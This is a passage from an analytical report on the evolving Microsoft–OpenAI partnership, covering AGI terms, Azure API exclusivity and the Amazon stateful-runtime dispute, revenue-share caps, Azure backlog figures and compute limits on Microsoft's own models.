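It is unclear from the public record whether those terms survived. The companies called the new deal an amendment, and an amendment normally leaves in place whatever it does not change. They had also confirmed the AGI definition and procedure only two months earlier. On the other hand, they said they wanted to simplify the partnership, and it would be strange to keep a panel of experts to decide so little. It is more likely than not that the research rights still end early if the panel verifies AGI.

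News reports from later in the year do not resolve this either. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported on 28 July that the companies had revised their partnership "again". But they had already announced the change it describes, the loss of Microsoft's exclusive access, in April, so this was probably a late account of the same amendment.

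If the remaining terms survived, OpenAI has much less reason to declare AGI than it had in 2025, and it might well choose not to. Verification in mid-2028 would still deny Microsoft two and a half years of research access, but it would not save OpenAI any revenue share payments. The declaration would also lift the compute thresholds, which would free Microsoft to train larger models with OpenAI's technology.

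AGI may still matter in OpenAI's dealings with other companies. The Information reported, according to Reuters, that part of Amazon's contribution to a $110 billion funding round in early 2026 could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. After that round, Altman told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI was therefore no longer signing deals that end when AGI arrives.

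## Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API

In early 2026, Azure was the only cloud that could host OpenAI's API for ordinary commercial customers. Microsoft gave up that right on 27 April, two months after Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. During those two months, Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly came close to a lawsuit over whether the right covered AI agents that retain memory of their work.

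### What stayed on Azure in October 2025

In their October 2025 agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft kept Azure as the exclusive host of OpenAI's API until AGI. OpenAI gained the right to develop some products jointly with other companies. Joint API products had to run on Azure, while non-API products could run on any cloud.

The companies did not publish a definition of "API product". ChatGPT is presumably a non-API product, because it is a finished application that people use directly. A service that lets a bank's software send documents to a GPT model and get summaries back is an API product. Products between these two are harder to classify, such as one that a company's programmers connect to their own databases and start from their own code, and that then works for days without them. Such a product has an API, as most business software does, but the customer is paying for much more than access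 to a model.

OpenAI could give API access on any cloud only to US government national security customers. This exception let an intelligence agency with classified files on Amazon's servers use the models there, but it did not cover a hospital with equally strict rules about its data.

Amazon's customers could still use OpenAI's models. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), told Stratechery in April 2026 that many start-ups kept their ordinary computing on AWS and called OpenAI's API directly. Their requests then left Amazon's cloud, which hardly matters to a two-person start-up. A large bank doing the same would have to approve another supplier, pay a separate bill and let data out of the network its security team controls.

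Ben Thompson of Stratechery argues that many big companies cared most about getting models on the cloud they already used, and that this helped Anthropic. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* reports that Anthropic's Claude became the first leading model family on all three major clouds in November 2025. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, made a similar point in an internal memo, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (13 April 2026). She wrote that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many, she added, was Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers. She described demand there as "frankly staggering", but this warrants some caution because she was promoting a new sales channel to her own staff.

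### The Amazon deal and the joint statement

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI also added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract for AWS computing. As part of the expansion, it committed to use about two gigawatts of computing capacity running on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

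Two products in the deal were close to what Microsoft's rights covered. The first was a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for agents, which OpenAI and Amazon would build together and offer on Bedrock. A runtime is the software that keeps a program running, and agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using other software. The second was Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies to build and manage teams of agents. AWS became the only outside cloud company that could distribute Frontier.

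The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Azure remained the exclusive cloud provider of "stateless" OpenAI APIs. Any stateless calls to OpenAI's models resulting from a partnership with another company, including Amazon, "would be hosted on Azure". Frontier would also stay on Azure. Sam Altman wrote on social media that "our stateless API will remain exclusive to Azure", VentureBeat reported.

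The word "stateless" first appeared in the companies' February statement. In October they had referred only to "Azure API exclusivity" and "API products", without mentioning memory. They said in February that none of the October terms had changed, so the full contract may always have limited Azure's exclusivity to stateless APIs. If it did not, Microsoft had endorsed a narrower description of its right than the one it published in October.

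### A single request and a long task

A stateless API keeps no memory of earlier requests. Suppose an online shoe shop runs its website on AWS, and a shopper asks its chatbot whether she can return a pair of boots. The shop's software puts her question, the returns policy and her order details into one request and sends it to OpenAI's API. The model, which runs on Azure, writes an answer, and the API sends it back.

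If the shopper then asks, "Even if I've worn them once?", the model has no record of what "them" refers to, so the shop's software has to resend the policy, the order and the first exchange along with the new question. The shop stores the conversation on AWS, and the model runs on Azure.

A stateful service keeps that record itself. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) lists what the runtime carries from step to step: memory and history, the state of tools and workflows, and the limits on what the agent may do. With a stateless API, the customer's programmers have to build all this themselves, including a way to resume a task safely after an interruption.

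Suppose the same shop gets an invoice for 500 pairs of boots when its warehouse counted only 480. An agent in the runtime might handle it like this:

1. A programmer starts the agent on Bedrock and lets it read the shop's records, but not pay anyone without a manager's approval.
2. The runtime passes the invoice to the model, which replies that it needs the warehouse count.
3. The runtime fetches the count from the shop's database on AWS, saves it, and calls the model again with both documents. The model finds the gap and drafts an email to the supplier.
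4. Two days later the supplier admits the mistake. The runtime loads the saved work and gives the model the full history, and the model recommends paying for 480 pairs.
5. A manager approves, and the runtime records the approval and makes the payment.

The memory, the permissions and the shop's data are all on AWS. But the runtime called the model three times, in steps 2, 3 and 4, and each time the model received text, returned text and stored nothing. Technically, each call was very close to what happened with the shopper's question.

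If those three uses counted as stateless API calls, they had to run on Azure, and Amazon could host only the software around the model. If they counted as internal parts of a stateful product, the whole task could run on AWS. OpenAI and Amazon hoped to sell the service to thousands of large companies, so the classification could decide whether Azure or AWS earned most of the computing revenue.

### Who had the better case

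According to TechSpot, OpenAI argued that Microsoft's exclusivity covered only stateless access, and that OpenAI could build products with other companies as long as it did not offer them primarily as APIs. Microsoft replied that nobody could realistically build a business system on this scale without relying on stateless calls.

Microsoft was probably right about the engineering. A language model does not normally remember anything between calls, so an agent's memory has to come from the software around it. But that does not settle what the contract meant. A mill with the exclusive right to sell flour in a town normally can't stop a baker from selling bread there, unless its contract also covers products containing flour.

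Microsoft could point to the joint statement, which covered "any" stateless calls resulting from the work with Amazon. It could also argue that the runtime was itself an API product developed with a third party, since programmers would control it from their own code. OpenAI could respond that Microsoft agreed in the same statement that collaborations like the Amazon one "were always contemplated under our agreements". Microsoft would probably not have agreed to that wording if it planned to sue over the deal.

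*OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* concluded that a runtime fell outside Microsoft's right, though Azure would host the stateless calls. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on Amazon's board. OpenAI and Amazon do not seem to have planned the compromise that the article's reading suggests, with the runtime on AWS and the model on Azure. OpenAI said it would use the Trainium chips partly to meet demand for the runtime. In April, Garman said the models would run through Bedrock on a mix of Trainium and other chips.

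Sources also seem to conflict on where customers would use Frontier. VentureBeat, which corrected its article on this point in March, and *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* both report that customers who bought Frontier from OpenAI would use it on Azure, while those who bought it through Amazon would use it on AWS. In the joint statement, the companies wrote that OpenAI's "first party products, including Frontier" would stay on Azure, and they made no exception for Amazon's customers. The accounts agree only if "first party" meant the version that OpenAI sold directly.

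The table applies the published terms as they stood just before the April amendment.

| Service | Where it could run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An API request from a commercial customer | Azure | API exclusivity |
| An API request from a US national security customer | Any cloud | Exception in the October agreement |
| ChatGPT | Any cloud | Presumably a non-API product |
| Frontier, bought from OpenAI | Azure | Joint statement of February 2026 |
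| Frontier, bought through AWS | Disputed | The joint statement made no exception for AWS |
| The Stateful Runtime Environment | Disputed | Stateful, but dependent on calls that look stateless |

### The threat of a lawsuit

On 18 March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI. Tanna (2026) summarised the story for Reuters in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, but Reuters could not immediately verify it. Microsoft executives reportedly thought that offering Frontier through AWS would break the spirit of the company's agreement with OpenAI, "if not the letter". An unnamed source close to Microsoft told the newspaper that the company would sue if Amazon and OpenAI broke the contract. The companies were in talks to settle the matter before Frontier launched on AWS.

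The phrase about the spirit of the agreement suggests doubt about the wording, since companies that are sure of the wording usually rely on it. Still, the disagreement was clearly real. Microsoft told reporters it was confident that OpenAI understood the importance of living up to its legal obligations, and TechSpot noted that Microsoft did not deny considering a lawsuit.

Microsoft also had good reasons not to sue. Amazon's remaining $35 billion depended on the cloud partnership surviving, according to securities filings that GeekWire reviewed. A court victory that ended the partnership could have deprived OpenAI, in which Microsoft held a large stake, of that money. Microsoft was also entitled to a share of OpenAI's revenue from other clouds, as the companies had confirmed in February, so it would earn money from every sale on AWS. The threat of a lawsuit was probably more useful to Microsoft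 in negotiations than a lawsuit would have been, and Foley confirms that Microsoft never took legal action.

On Friday 24 April, Thompson interviewed Altman and Garman about the new service, by then called Bedrock Managed Agents. Thompson said he did not think OpenAI could simply offer its models on AWS. Altman agreed with him that Azure customers had direct access to the API, while Amazon offered a managed service. When Thompson asked whether this would cause trouble under the existing terms, Altman said he felt "very good about this as a way to start", and that things would evolve. On Sunday, Thompson heard that Microsoft would announce something the next morning, and wondered whether it would be a lawsuit.

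### The April 2026 amendment

Microsoft and OpenAI instead announced an amended agreement on Monday 27 April. It allowed OpenAI to sell all its products on any cloud, whether or not they were stateless. It also made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive.

In their official explanation, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote that the pace of innovation required their partnership to keep changing, and that they wanted to make it simpler and more predictable. They did not mention Amazon. Their wish for a simpler agreement is believable, though, because this was at least the third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

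Thompson argues more convincingly that Microsoft gave up an advantage for Azure to protect its investment in OpenAI. Azure had gained customers by being the only big cloud with OpenAI's models, but the exclusivity was holding OpenAI back while Anthropic grew quickly, and Microsoft owned part of OpenAI. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resold, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes as the exchange for ending exclusivity. Wes Miller of Directions on Microsoft suggested that the change should also distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking customers in.

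Until 27 April, no cloud company other than Microsoft could offer customers OpenAI's API, as SiliconANGLE notes. OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google's cloud, but those deals let it run its services on other companies' computers and let Amazon distribute Frontier. Foley cited them in writing that the amendment seemed to give Microsoft's approval to what was already happening, which understates the change.

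Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", a title the companies did not define, and OpenAI's products must still appear "first on Azure" unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Foley paraphrases this condition as Microsoft being "unable or unwilling", which is probably what the companies meant. The "and" could also mean that the exception applies only when Azure lacks a feature and Microsoft decides not to add it. Microsoft might then be able to delay a launch for a while by promising to build the feature.

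The companies also did not say how long a product must be on Azure before it can appear elsewhere. The length of that lead determines whether Azure gets a serious advantage or almost none.

### OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud

The day after the amendment, OpenAI (2026) put its best model at the time, GPT-5.5, on Bedrock in limited preview, along with its coding agent Codex and Bedrock Managed Agents. Customers with AWS spending commitments could count their use of Codex towards them.

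The rule that OpenAI's products ship first on Azure does not cover every service that contains an OpenAI model. Managed Agents launched only on AWS, and Altman had told Stratechery that OpenAI was offering it exclusively with Amazon. The companies may treat the service as Amazon's product rather than OpenAI's, or Microsoft may have chosen not to support it.

Amazon (2026) lists the releases that followed. GPT-5.5 and Codex were released more widely on Bedrock in June. The three GPT-5.6 models became generally available there on 9 July at OpenAI's own prices, and two cybersecurity models followed in August for selected customers. GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, became generally available on Bedrock on 8 September.

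Direct access to the models, which Azure's exclusivity had kept off AWS, therefore reached general release within months. The stateful service that caused the dispute has been slower, and AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI*, still labels it a preview. According to AWS, the runtime handles both the model's calculations and the agent's memory inside the customer's AWS environment. Microsoft could have challenged this arrangement under the old terms.

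### Was there another revision in July?

Malik reported a further revision in July, but every term in that report matches the April amendment, including the term that OpenAI's products ship first on Azure. Malik gives no date for the supposed new agreement and cites no new document.

Malik also writes that the previous agreement kept some API products exclusive to Azure, which describes the October 2025 terms. If the companies had signed a new agreement in July, the previous one would have been the April agreement, which had already ended the exclusivity. By 28 July, OpenAI's newest models had been on general sale through Amazon for almost three weeks.

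A later article supports the same conclusion. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai on 7 August 2026, reviews recent changes in the partnership and dates the latest to April. Malik's article almost certainly repeats the April news, and the cloud terms of 27 April are still the latest the companies have published.

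## The shareholding, the revenue share and the Azure purchases

Microsoft makes money from OpenAI in three ways. It owns about a quarter of the company, receives a share of its revenue, and sells it computing on Azure. The revenue share and the computing sales together brought in $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Microsoft's annual report. That is about twice what Microsoft had paid into OpenAI since 2019.

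### A quarter of OpenAI

After the October 2025 recapitalisation, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI. The two companies valued this stake at about $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The 27% is "as-converted" and diluted, so it counts the shares that would exist if investors converted their other securities and employees exercised their share options.

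The companies also said that Microsoft's stake was 32.5% before the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds. Microsoft did not have to sell any shares for its stake to fall. If OpenAI had 100 shares and Microsoft owned 32.5 of them, issuing about 20 new shares to other investors would reduce Microsoft's stake to 27%.

Microsoft's stake shrank again as OpenAI raised more money in 2026, including from Amazon. By 30 June, Microsoft put its stake at about 25%. A stake of that size would be worth $125 billion at the October 2025 valuation, and each $100 billion increase in OpenAI's value would add about $25 billion.

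Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion in total and had paid $11.7 billion of it by the end of 2025, according to Microsoft's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q*. Its stake, valued at $135 billion, was worth more than eleven times what it had paid and exceeded the $92 billion return it was hoping for in early 2023. But OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, and Microsoft would probably get much less if it tried to sell its whole stake at once.

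### The $10 billion gain

Very little of the $135 billion appears in Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI, which means it records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses rather than what its stake might sell for. At the end of 2025, it valued all its equity-method investments, including OpenAI, at $11.5 billion.

Microsoft uses a variant called hypothetical liquidation at book value. Each quarter, it calculates how much it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at the values in its accounts. Microsoft records a gain if that amount has risen and a loss if it has fallen.

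Under this method, an investor can record a gain when its stake shrinks. Suppose a start-up has net assets of $10 billion and an investor is entitled to 40% of them, or $4 billion. New shareholders then put in $20 billion, which raises net assets to $30 billion and reduces the investor's share to 30%, or $9 billion. The investor records a gain of $5 billion, although it has received no cash.

Accountants call this a dilution gain, and it is the main reason Microsoft recorded a net gain of $10 billion on OpenAI in the last quarter of 2025, or $7.6 billion after tax. The tax was also mostly an accounting entry, since Microsoft described it as deferred.

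The gain made Microsoft's business appear to be growing much faster than it was. Microsoft (2026) reported that net income for the quarter rose 60% to $38.5 billion, but without OpenAI it rose 23% to $30.9 billion. In the previous quarter, the investment had reduced net income by $3.1 billion. The figures without OpenAI, which Microsoft also publishes, are therefore better for comparing its profits from one quarter to the next.

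In January 2026 GeekWire reported that Microsoft expected to record losses on the investment in later quarters, as OpenAI spent its cash. Those losses have hardly appeared so far. Microsoft (2026) reported in April that the investment cost it only $14 million after tax in the March quarter, and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show that it added $207 million in the September quarter. OpenAI probably kept losing money, but its new funding rounds likely gave Microsoft further dilution gains that roughly offset Microsoft's share of the losses.

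### Who paid whom

Until April 2026, OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20%, including revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions. Until the same date, Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products, such as access to the GPT models through Azure.

The October 2025 terms let OpenAI spread its revenue-share payments over a longer period, but the companies did not publish a schedule. Suppose OpenAI owed $4 billion for one year's revenue and could pay it in four equal yearly instalments. Microsoft would still get the full amount, but after the first instalment OpenAI would have $3 billion to use until the remaining payments came due. Unless OpenAI paid interest, the delay would amount to a free loan from Microsoft.

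There is little sign of such a loan in Microsoft's accounts. According to the annual report, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion on 30 June 2026. In the following quarter OpenAI brought in revenue of about $10 billion, and at that rate $6.0 billion is about eight weeks' worth. Microsoft generally asks customers to pay within 30 to 60 days, so most of the debt could be recent bills. If OpenAI had put off paying much of its revenue share, the debt should have been larger, unless Microsoft records the money only when it is due.

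Since the April 2026 amendment, only OpenAI pays a revenue share, and its payments stop at the end of 2030 or when they reach a total cap. The companies announced the cap without giving its amount, but press reports put it at $38 billion.

### When a $38 billion cap would bind

At 20%, OpenAI would reach a $38 billion cap after earning $190 billion in revenue. That would be an average of $38 billion in revenue a year from 2026 through 2030.

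The table illustrates one possible outcome, using made-up revenue figures. It assumes that the companies count payments towards the cap from the start of 2026.

| Year | OpenAI's revenue | 20% of revenue | Paid to Microsoft | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $35 billion | $7 billion | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| 2027 | $55 billion | $11 billion | $11 billion | $18 billion |
| 2028 | $80 billion | $16 billion | $16 billion | $34 billion |
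| 2029 | $100 billion | $20 billion | $4 billion | $38 billion |
| 2030 | $120 billion | $24 billion | Nothing | $38 billion |

In this case OpenAI would stop paying around mid-March 2029, and the cap would save it $40 billion by the end of 2030. If its revenue instead stayed at $30 billion a year, it would pay $6 billion a year, or $30 billion in all, and the cap would make no difference.

OpenAI's payments will probably reach the cap. By the end of 2025 its annualized revenue was more than $20 billion, about ten times the level of two years earlier, so growth would have to slow very sharply for average annual revenue to stay below $38 billion. If the $38 billion cap includes payments made before 2026, OpenAI will reach it sooner.

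Microsoft therefore agreed to give up a lot of money if OpenAI does extremely well, in return for protection against the payments ending early. In the example, if the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027 under the old terms, Microsoft would have received a share of only two years' revenue, worth $18 billion. There is still no minimum payment, so if OpenAI's sales collapse, so will the payments to Microsoft.

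The cap also costs Microsoft a little less than it seems to, because Microsoft owns a quarter of OpenAI, and any money OpenAI keeps makes that stake more valuable.

### The $250 billion order

In the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI committed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing business. The companies announced both terms in the same sentence, so they very likely traded one for the other.

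Microsoft probably did well to trade its right of first refusal for a firm order of $250 billion. The right is only useful to a supplier with machines to spare, and Microsoft had been short of them. A firm order is much easier to plan around, because Microsoft can build data centres knowing that a customer has promised to use them. But OpenAI might not have the money. At its late-2025 rate of sales, it would need about twelve years to bring in $250 billion.

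Microsoft soon included the $250 billion in its remaining performance obligations, the value of what customers have contracted to buy and Microsoft has yet to deliver. If a hospital signs a three-year Azure contract for $30 million and uses $10 million in the first year, the other $20 million is still included in this figure.

At the end of September 2025, Microsoft's commercial backlog was $392 billion. According to the transcript summary *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, that figure did not include OpenAI's new order, which the companies announced a month later. By the end of December the backlog had reached $625 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. About 45% of it, or roughly $281 billion, came from OpenAI, GeekWire reported.

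The backlog had grown by 110% in a year, so it must have been about $298 billion at the end of 2024. Customers other than OpenAI accounted for about $344 billion at the end of 2025, and GeekWire reported that their part had grown by 28%, from about $269 billion. That leaves about $29 billion for OpenAI at the end of 2024, so its part grew by about $250 billion, roughly the size of the new order. These figures are approximate because the 45% is rounded, but nearly the whole order appears to have entered the backlog at once.

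The backlog has grown little since then, standing at $678 billion at the end of June 2026 and $677 billion at the end of September. Microsoft expects to recognize about 30% of the June backlog as revenue within twelve months.

The companies have not said how many years OpenAI has to spend the $250 billion. At the rate of the September 2026 quarter, about $40 billion a year, it would take a little over six years, or longer given that some of that $40 billion is revenue share, which doesn't buy computing. If the deadline is earlier than that, OpenAI will have to increase its spending on Azure considerably.

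In its annual report, Microsoft warned that some of its AI partners are also major Azure customers and that they might change what they buy, so that expected demand "may not materialize". This warning is more serious than most in annual reports. Microsoft spent $116 billion on property and equipment in the year to June 2026, and it had signed leases worth another $329 billion, mainly for data centres, that had not yet begun. Some of these leases last 20 years. If OpenAI cut back, Microsoft would still have to pay for them. It could rent the machines to other customers, and at the moment it would probably find them quickly, but a crisis at OpenAI might well come when demand for AI was falling everywhere.

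### What OpenAI brings in

OpenAI accounted for about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion in the year to June 2026. Its share rose to about 11%, or $10 billion, in the quarter to 30 September, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and its Surface devices.

OpenAI seems to have become this important only recently. Microsoft reported that no single customer brought in more than 10% of its revenue in the quarter to March 2026.

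OpenAI matters even more to Microsoft's growth. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft's revenue averaged about $83 billion a quarter, including $6 billion from OpenAI. In the September quarter, it was $92.3 billion, including $10 billion from OpenAI. OpenAI therefore supplied $4 billion of an increase of just over $9 billion, or more than 40%. Few companies get that much of their growth from one customer, though this is only one quarter and Microsoft's sales vary with the seasons.

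OpenAI's portion of Azure revenue is harder to measure. Azure's revenue in the September quarter was $33.2 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). If the $10 billion from OpenAI were all for Azure services, it would make up 30% of Azure's revenue. The true figure is lower because the $10 billion includes the revenue share, and Microsoft does not publish the two amounts separately.

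These figures are before Microsoft's costs for the chips, buildings and electricity that OpenAI uses, and Microsoft does not disclose how much is left after it pays them. The revenue share costs Microsoft almost nothing to collect, so if OpenAI reaches the cap in 2029, Microsoft will lose some of its most profitable revenue from the partnership, even if sales of computing keep growing.

### Does 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue come from OpenAI?

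In August 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reported an estimate drawn from Microsoft's filings. This can be roughly checked against Microsoft's April announcement that its AI business had reached an annual run rate of $37 billion, up 123% on the year before.

The $24.1 billion Microsoft recorded from OpenAI covers a whole year, while the $37 billion is a run rate, which scales revenue from a short period up to a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 65%, but they aren't directly comparable, because in a fast-growing business the run rate near the end of a year is normally higher than that year's revenue.

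It is fairer to compare OpenAI's $24.1 billion with an estimate of Microsoft's AI revenue for the full fiscal year. Growth of 123% means that the run rate was about $17 billion in spring 2025. If it rose at a steady pace from then until June 2026, Microsoft's AI revenue for the fiscal year was about $34 billion. OpenAI's share would be about 70%.

So the estimate holds if Microsoft counts OpenAI's revenue share as AI revenue, which is unclear. If it does not, the revenue share has to be subtracted from the $24.1 billion. If OpenAI earned $20 billion that year, roughly its annual rate at the halfway point, and paid Microsoft 20% of it, or $4 billion, that leaves $20.1 billion, about 60% of Microsoft's AI revenue. A reasonable range for OpenAI's share is therefore 60% to 70%, and in either case OpenAI brought in more than all of Microsoft's other AI customers combined.

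The word "entirely" in the headline is harder to defend, because Microsoft can depend on OpenAI as a supplier as well as a customer. The 70% covers only OpenAI's role as a customer. The rest of Microsoft's AI revenue includes Copilot subscriptions, and Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so Microsoft also needs OpenAI's technology to earn some of the other 30%.

If Suleyman's plan produced a model good enough to replace GPT in Copilot, Microsoft would need OpenAI much less as a supplier, but OpenAI would still be its biggest AI customer. Better models would reduce Microsoft's financial dependence on OpenAI only indirectly, by helping Microsoft sell more AI to other customers.

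Microsoft could survive the loss of OpenAI's business. Its operating income in the year to June 2026 was $155 billion, more than six times its revenue from OpenAI. But losing that business would slow Microsoft's growth and weaken the case for its data centres.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. The $24.1 billion that Microsoft recorded from it in the year to June 2026 was more than OpenAI's total revenue for calendar 2025. OpenAI also has many other bills, so it can keep up its payments only by growing very fast or raising more money from investors. It has described Microsoft as a risk to its business, which is fair because Microsoft supplies much of its computing, takes a share of its revenue, and uses its own models to compete with OpenAI for customers.

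## Microsoft's right to build its own frontier models

Before October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI prohibited it from pursuing AGI on its own and limited how much computation it could use to train a model. The October agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI, alone or with other companies, and limited computation only for models built with OpenAI's intellectual property. Suleyman's plan for self-sufficiency depends on this change, although Microsoft had started work on the plan about a year earlier.

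### What the earlier contract ruled out

Suleyman gave the clearest public account of the old terms in December 2025, when he told Bloomberg that until a few weeks earlier Microsoft "was not allowed — by contract" to pursue AGI or superintelligence independently. He said that under the 2019 deal, OpenAI was to build AGI and Microsoft was to build the chips and data centres. The two companies had indirectly confirmed the restriction in their October announcement, writing that Microsoft can "now" pursue AGI independently.

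The end date of the bar on Microsoft building its own AGI comes from unnamed sources. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* cites the Wall Street Journal for that date. Briefly's *OpenAI used to prevent Microsoft pursuing AGI*, which summarizes a Business Insider article, says the bar ran "through 2030", which could mean it lasted a year longer. The later date is more likely because Microsoft's main rights under the old contract also ran through 2030.

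Under those terms, Microsoft would have become free to build AGI in January 2031, just as its licence to OpenAI's new models ran out. Building a frontier lab takes years, so unless OpenAI renewed the licence, Microsoft would have had to buy models from someone else while it caught up.

A bar on pursuing AGI is hard to enforce, because almost any improvement to a language model could count as a step towards AGI. A limit on computation is much easier to check. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the old contract also limited computation. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman said. The companies have not published the limit.

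Microsoft could still train models under these terms. Briefly reports that it mostly built small ones and adapted existing ones for new purposes. According to The Decoder, Microsoft started developing cheaper models, including its Phi family, after OpenAI failed to deliver Arrakis, a model meant to cost less to run. At the Musk trial in 2026, Nadella argued that Microsoft had risked its research and development as well as its money by outsourcing the work, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*.

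### Counting the operations in a training run

The old limit was measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed. Goldman and Kahn define the unit as operations per second, but they also describe the limit as an approximation of the cumulative computing power used in training.

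The two quantities differ as speed differs from distance. The contract probably limited total computation, because a limit on speed alone would have let Microsoft train as large a model as it liked by running a slower computer for longer.

Researchers often estimate that total by multiplying six by the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens in its training data. Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards.

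MAI-Thinking-1, a model that Microsoft announced in June 2026, uses 35 billion parameters for each token, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI* (2026). Suppose that Microsoft trained it on 10 trillion tokens, a figure assumed here for illustration:

6 × 35 billion × 10 trillion = 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

If one chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would finish in about six days. This estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning that turns a language model into a reasoning model, which can add a lot.

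A model with ten times as many active parameters and five times as much data would need fifty times the computation, or about 10²⁶ operations. The same 10,000 chips would take ten months to train it. A limit of 10²⁵, for example, would have allowed the first model and ruled out the second, however many chips Microsoft owned.

### What Microsoft gained in October 2025

The published October terms set no limit on models that Microsoft builds without OpenAI's IP. If Microsoft uses that IP to develop AGI before AGI is declared, the models are "subject to compute thresholds". OpenAI and Microsoft described these thresholds as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today".

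Journalists disagreed about what the thresholds meant. Ticong read them as upper limits, while *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* took them as a minimum that Microsoft's models had to exceed. An upper limit makes far more sense, because the old contract had one and OpenAI had no obvious reason to insist that a competitor build bigger models. Alternatively, crossing a threshold might only trigger a further step, such as asking for OpenAI's consent.

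Other reports misstated the scope of the thresholds. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Microsoft contract negotiation is a necessary step toward a future IPO* suggested that Microsoft would have to throttle any AGI it developed, but the thresholds apply only if Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP. VentureBeat made the opposite mistake, writing that the new deal had removed the restrictions.

A fixed limit becomes more restrictive each year as leading models grow, even if it starts out "significantly larger" than them. In *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, an episode of The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, Suleyman said that the computation applied to AI models had grown a trillion-fold in 15 years, an average of a little over six-fold a year. If growth continued at that pace, the leading labs would pass a threshold ten times the size of the leading systems of October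 2025 around January 2027, and one a hundred times their size around April 2028.

The companies have not said whether the limit rises over time, though the plural "thresholds" is consistent with a series of increases. They also referred to the "size of systems", which might mean the size of the computer rather than the total number of operations. If so, Microsoft could at least partly get around the limit by training for longer.

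Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft gained its new freedom in return for letting OpenAI buy computing from other companies, because OpenAI wanted more data centres than Microsoft wanted to build. This is probably true, but giving up its right of first refusal probably also helped Microsoft secure OpenAI's $250 billion Azure order.

### A model from scratch and a model built on OpenAI's work

Suppose Microsoft has two projects to build AGI. In the first, its researchers start with random weights and use their own methods and data. In the second, they take the weights of an OpenAI model and train it much further. The table shows the limits on each project under the terms announced in October 2025.

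| Period | From scratch, without OpenAI's IP | Built with OpenAI's IP |
|---|---|---|
| Before the October 2025 agreement | No pursuit of AGI, and a cap on training compute | No pursuit of AGI, and a cap on training compute |
| After the agreement, before AGI is declared | No published compute limit | Compute thresholds |
| After AGI is declared | No published compute limit | No compute thresholds, but the licence still has to cover the use |

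The thresholds apply only when Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP "to develop AGI". A GPT model tuned to repair spreadsheets is presumably not an attempt at AGI, so Microsoft could train it as much as it wanted. The companies have not explained how they would tell a very capable office assistant from an early attempt at AGI.

"From scratch" is also ambiguous. It normally means that a model's weights start out random, but OpenAI's IP includes its confidential methods as well as its weights. If an engineer learned a confidential training method through Microsoft's research rights and used it to train a new network, the model would be built from scratch but still use OpenAI's IP. OpenAI could argue that the thresholds applied to that model.

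Companies with this problem sometimes keep two teams apart, so that the people building the new product never see the other company's secrets. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft does this. Doing so would force its researchers to rediscover things that Microsoft already has the right to know.

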